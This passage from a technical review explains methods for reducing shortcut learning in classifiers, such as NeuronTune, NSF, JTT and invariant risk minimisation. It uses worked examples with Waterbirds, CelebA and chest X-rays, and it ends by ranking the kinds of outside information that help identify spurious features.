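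### NeuronTune: switching off misleading neurons

Zheng and colleagues' own method, NeuronTune, uses a model's mistakes to find the neurons that contribute to them. It examines the layer just before the final one and gives each neuron a score for each class:

score = median activation on the class's misclassified images − median activation on its correctly classified images

Suppose a neuron responds to land. Its median activation might be 0.8 on the waterbirds the model gets wrong, most of which are on land, and 0.1 on those it gets right, for a score of 0.7. A neuron that responds to webbed feet might have medians of 0.3 and 0.6, for a score of −0.3.

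NeuronTune sets every neuron with a positive score for any class to zero and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. It repeats both steps and keeps the version whose scores have the largest sum of absolute values. It uses this sum instead of worst-group accuracy to choose a model, so it needs no group labels.

The method needs labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, because a model makes too few informative mistakes on examples it has memorised. When Zheng and colleagues scored the neurons on training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA and from 72.1% to 42.0% on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is below the 67.9% that ordinary training achieves.

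The theory behind NeuronTune explains only part of the improvement seen in experiments. In Zheng and colleagues' linear model, if the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is much less noisy than the core feature, ordinary training gives the core feature a weight of about 0.1 and the spurious feature about 0.9. NeuronTune raises the core weight to about 0.9 but leaves the spurious weight unchanged. When the two features disagree, the spurious feature therefore outweighs the core feature by about 0.8 after ordinary training, and the two are about equal after NeuronTune. Real networks improved by much more than this.

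### Grouping examples by their position

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), a method that uses each example's position relative to the others instead of the model's mistakes. NSF assumes that exceptions lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of their own.

Suppose a network has two activations, one for the background (2 for water, −2 for land) and one for the bird (1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds). If 95% of each kind of bird appear on their usual background, the average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from the average waterbird and only 4.0 from the average landbird, so NSF identifies it as an exception.

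NSF then averages the ordinary waterbirds, (2, 1), and the exceptions, (−2, 1), and finds the midpoint, (0, 1), where the background has no effect. The method learns to rescale each activation so that all waterbirds move towards (0, 1) and all landbirds towards (0, −1), which shrinks the background activation to zero. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of ordinary examples and exceptions.

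NSF can fail when the background is weaker. If the background's values are 1 and −1, a waterbird on land has a squared distance of 3.6 from the average waterbird and 4.0 from the average landbird. It looks like an ordinary waterbird, so NSF finds no exceptions to learn from. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold for weaker shortcuts.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. The NSF figures come from Li, Liu and colleagues and the others from Zheng and colleagues.

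| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| JTT | For choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| JTT | None | 84.2% | 52.3% | not given |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| NeuronTune, retrained on half the validation data | None | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| NSF | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
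| DFR | For retraining and choosing settings | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |

NeuronTune and NSF do about as well as DFR, which needs group labels. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested NSF on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% that Group DRO reached with group labels, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Once the network has computed its features, the correction takes seconds.

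The Waterbirds results are less impressive than they look because NeuronTune and NSF both learn from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. A developer's own validation set would normally lack this balance. CelebA is a fairer test because nobody balanced its validation set.

Differences in labelling also make the published comparisons unreliable. Li, Liu and colleagues list JTT as using no group labels, but their 81.1% for it on CelebA is the figure Zheng and colleagues report for JTT with group labels. NSF's advantage over JTT without group labels is therefore larger than their table shows. For DFR on online comments, one paper reports 81.8% and the other 70.1%, perhaps because the two papers define the groups differently.

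### Two histories behind the same data

These methods work on the benchmarks, but we can't always tell from one dataset which feature is spurious, as with the digits and vehicles that always appeared together. The same problem can arise even when the features sometimes predict different labels. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half from patients with a certain disease. Some images have a pale patch and some a dark border.

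| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and border | 405 | 5 |
| Patch only | 45 | 45 |
| Border only | 45 | 45 |
| Neither | 5 | 405 |

At least two histories could have produced these numbers:

- The disease affects the lung and leaves a patch in 90% of ill patients, while 10% of healthy people have a similar patch for other reasons. The border comes from a scanner that the hospital uses for 90% of its ill patients and 10% of its healthy ones.
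- The disease causes the border and the scanner causes the patch, with the same percentages.

Suppose a second hospital chooses at random which patients go to that scanner. A model that uses only the patch will be right 90% of the time under the first history and 50% under the second. A model that uses both marks, and guesses when they disagree, will be right 70% of the time under either history. No model can average more than 70% across the two histories.

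The data include 100 X-rays in which the patch is misleading and 100 in which the border is misleading, so the problem isn't a lack of exceptions. Collecting a million more X-rays at the first hospital wouldn't help, because both histories would produce the same proportions. To tell the two histories apart, someone has to say what the scanner does or supply data from elsewhere.

### Using several sources of data

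Data from a second hospital can show which mark to trust. Suppose half of the patients there are ill, as at the first hospital, and the patch is still right 90% of the time, but the border is right only 60% of the time. A patient with a patch then has a 90% chance of being ill at either hospital, while the chance for a patient with a border drops from 90% at the first to 60% at the second. The border is therefore probably the spurious feature.

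Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds this comparison into training. Each source of data is called an environment. The network computes features Φ, and a last layer w turns them into an answer:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w, Φ), where w must be the best possible last layer for Φ in every environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If Φ included the border, the first hospital would need a last layer that trusts it more than the second hospital's does. No single w would be best for both, so the rule excludes the border. The strict rule is hard to enforce, so in practice developers add a penalty:

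minimise Σ [Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ with respect to w)²]

A slope of zero means that no small change to the last layer would reduce the loss in that environment.

Ye and colleagues mention a 2022 analysis by Chen, Xiong and colleagues that sets two conditions for this kind of learning, "falsity exposure" and "label balance". Simple examples show why such conditions matter, and how else IRM can fail:

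- **The shortcut is equally strong everywhere.** If ill patients had the border 90% of the time at both hospitals, it would look as reliable as the patch. Chest tubes could pass the test in this way at almost any hospital.
- **The environments have different rates of disease.** With the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH (34.2% and 1.2%), a patient with a patch would have an 82% chance of being ill at the first and a 10% chance at the second. IRM could therefore reject the patch, although it is the core feature. Reweighting the data so that the rates match would prevent this.
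- **Several shortcuts cancel out.** Suppose two scanner marks raise an ill patient's score by 2 and 1 points at one hospital, and by 1 and 2 at another. Their sum is 3 at both, so together they look like a stable sign of disease. It takes a third hospital, where the sum is different, to expose them.
- **The network memorises its training data.** This defeats IRM's penalty just as it defeats reweighting and Group DRO, because every slope is then close to zero.

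### Creating environments from a single dataset

Many datasets don't record where their examples came from. Some methods therefore try to split a dataset into environments automatically, but there can be more than one way to split it.

Someone could divide the 1,000 X-rays into 900 where the border gives the right answer and 100 where it gives the wrong one. The patch is right 90% of the time in both groups, so IRM would keep the patch and reject the border. But they could equally well divide the images by whether the patch is right. The border would then be right 90% of the time in both groups, so IRM would keep the border instead.

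Lin, Zhu and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that no method can learn which features are invariant without environment labels, unless it has additional information or makes further assumptions. Their method divides the data using additional information, such as when or where each example was collected. They also derive the conditions under which this identifies the invariant features.

JTT, NeuronTune and NSF seem to avoid this limit because they assume that the model relies mainly on the spurious feature. GRASP similarly assumes that whatever changes a language model most is spurious. When the assumption is wrong, a method can make a model worse. Suppose the patch is the core feature and is easier to learn than the border. JTT's first model will use the patch and get 100 X-rays wrong. If JTT then gives each of these a weight of 9, the patch will no longer predict the label, but the border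 will still be right 90% of the time, so the second model will learn the scanner.

Li, Liu and colleagues object that methods that treat simple features as spurious fail if the task changes from recognising digits to recognising their colours. They also tested NSF after swapping the label and the spurious feature in CelebA, so that the task was to recognise gender and hair colour was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. NSF therefore did little harm where the model had no serious shortcut, but one reversed dataset can't show that this is true in general.

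### When training favours the core feature

Developers would need less outside information if they could make ordinary training favour core features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studies when this happens. The paper models each training example as a player in a game. An example can push the network's weights towards the core feature or towards the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, as in biological evolution.

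They assume that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Let w₁ be the amount of training the core part has received, w₂ the amount the shortcut part has received, and γ the degree to which each strategy affects the other part. If a share α of the examples follows the core strategy, the payoffs are:

core: (1 + γw₂ − w₁) × (α − γ(1 − α))

shortcut: (1 − w₂ − γw₁) × (γα + 1 − α)

Early in training the network has mostly learned the shortcut, so suppose w₁ = 0.02, w₂ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5. The core strategy gives each example 1.18 if all of them follow it, compared with 0.59 for the shortcut strategy if all of them follow that instead. But when the examples are evenly split, the core strategy gives 0.30 and the shortcut strategy 0.44. The core strategy does better only when more than about 57% of the examples follow it.

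In full-batch training, each update combines all the examples in the dataset, so the examples that follow the shortcut strategy outweigh the few that follow the core strategy. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, all the examples eventually follow the shortcut strategy.

Most training uses mini-batches, which are small random sets of examples, so a few examples that follow the core strategy can end up in the same batch by chance. They get 1.18 each while the shortcut examples elsewhere get 0.59, so the core strategy spreads. When most examples follow the core strategy, a few shortcut examples that fill a batch get less than the others, so the shortcut doesn't spread. By the proof, the core strategy should therefore win in the long run when training uses mini-batches.

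The "long run" could be far longer than any real training, because the proof covers unlimited training time and a batch of 128 examples would very rarely contain only the few that follow the core strategy. Li, Gai and Zhang also note that a network that has already learned a lot about the shortcut is hard to steer away from it.

The experiments used handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. After full-batch training, the examples still separated by colour when compared by the direction in which each pushed the model's weights, but after training with batches of 128 they separated by digit. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose only from 97.1% to 98.1%, but accuracy on these images doesn't measure how much a model relies on colour. On the researchers' direct measure, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it.

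Mini-batches don't solve the problem by themselves. Zheng and colleagues trained their ordinary models with batches of 32 on Waterbirds and 128 on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was still only 72.6% and 47.2%, respectively. The theory also defines a core feature as one that always gives the right answer, so it can't be used to choose between the patch and the border, which are both right 90% of the time.

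Li, Gai and Zhang recommend that new algorithms give more influence to examples that follow the core strategy, separate the parts of the network that handle different features, and increase the benefit of using the core strategy over the shortcut. If nobody knows the shortcut in advance, the last approach requires the network to learn more of the shortcut before it can recognise it, and the network may then be unable to unlearn it.

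### What each kind of information makes possible

The table ranks the kinds of outside information from cheapest to most expensive in a typical project. The order can change, for example if a hospital already has data from several sites.

| Information | Main cost | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption, such as "the model learns the shortcut first" | None | Correction without labels, if the assumption is right |
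| The name of the spurious feature | An expert's time to find and explain it | Targeted edits and tests, even when the feature always matches the label |
| Records of where and when each example was collected | Little if they exist, but hard to recover later | Rejecting features whose link to the label changes between sources |
| New examples with ordinary labels | Collecting and labelling them | Finding a model's mistakes, but not deciding which feature is spurious |
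| Group labels for a small set | Checking each example for the feature | Choosing settings, retraining the last layer and measuring worst-group accuracy |
| Expert judgements of edited examples | Hours of expert work and a good editor | Training examples for groups that are missing from the data |
| New data in which the features disagree | Collecting data elsewhere or changing how people collect it | Correcting the model and testing it on real cases |

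Ranking the kinds of supervision by what they make possible gives a different order. New data in which the features disagree come first, because they can show which feature to trust and whether a correction worked. Expert judgements come second because they can fill empty groups, though they depend on realistic edits. Group labels come third because they need at least a few real exceptions. The name of the feature comes fourth. It lets a developer choose between the two histories of the X-rays, but the developer still has to find or make the exceptions.

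Records of where each example came from rank fifth, because they can't reveal a shortcut that is the same in every source. New examples with ordinary labels come next, because they leave the two histories equally likely. An assumption ranks last because the data can't be used to check whether it is true.

A developer should therefore start by recording where the data came from and asking an expert which features should not matter. Both take little effort compared with what they offer. The next step should usually be to collect a small set of group labels, which can take less work than it seems. To find the blond men in CelebA's validation set, someone has to check only the 3,056 images of blond people, not all 19,867 images. At five seconds each, that takes a little over four hours. Using group labels to choose JTT's settings raised its worst-group accuracy by almost 29 points.
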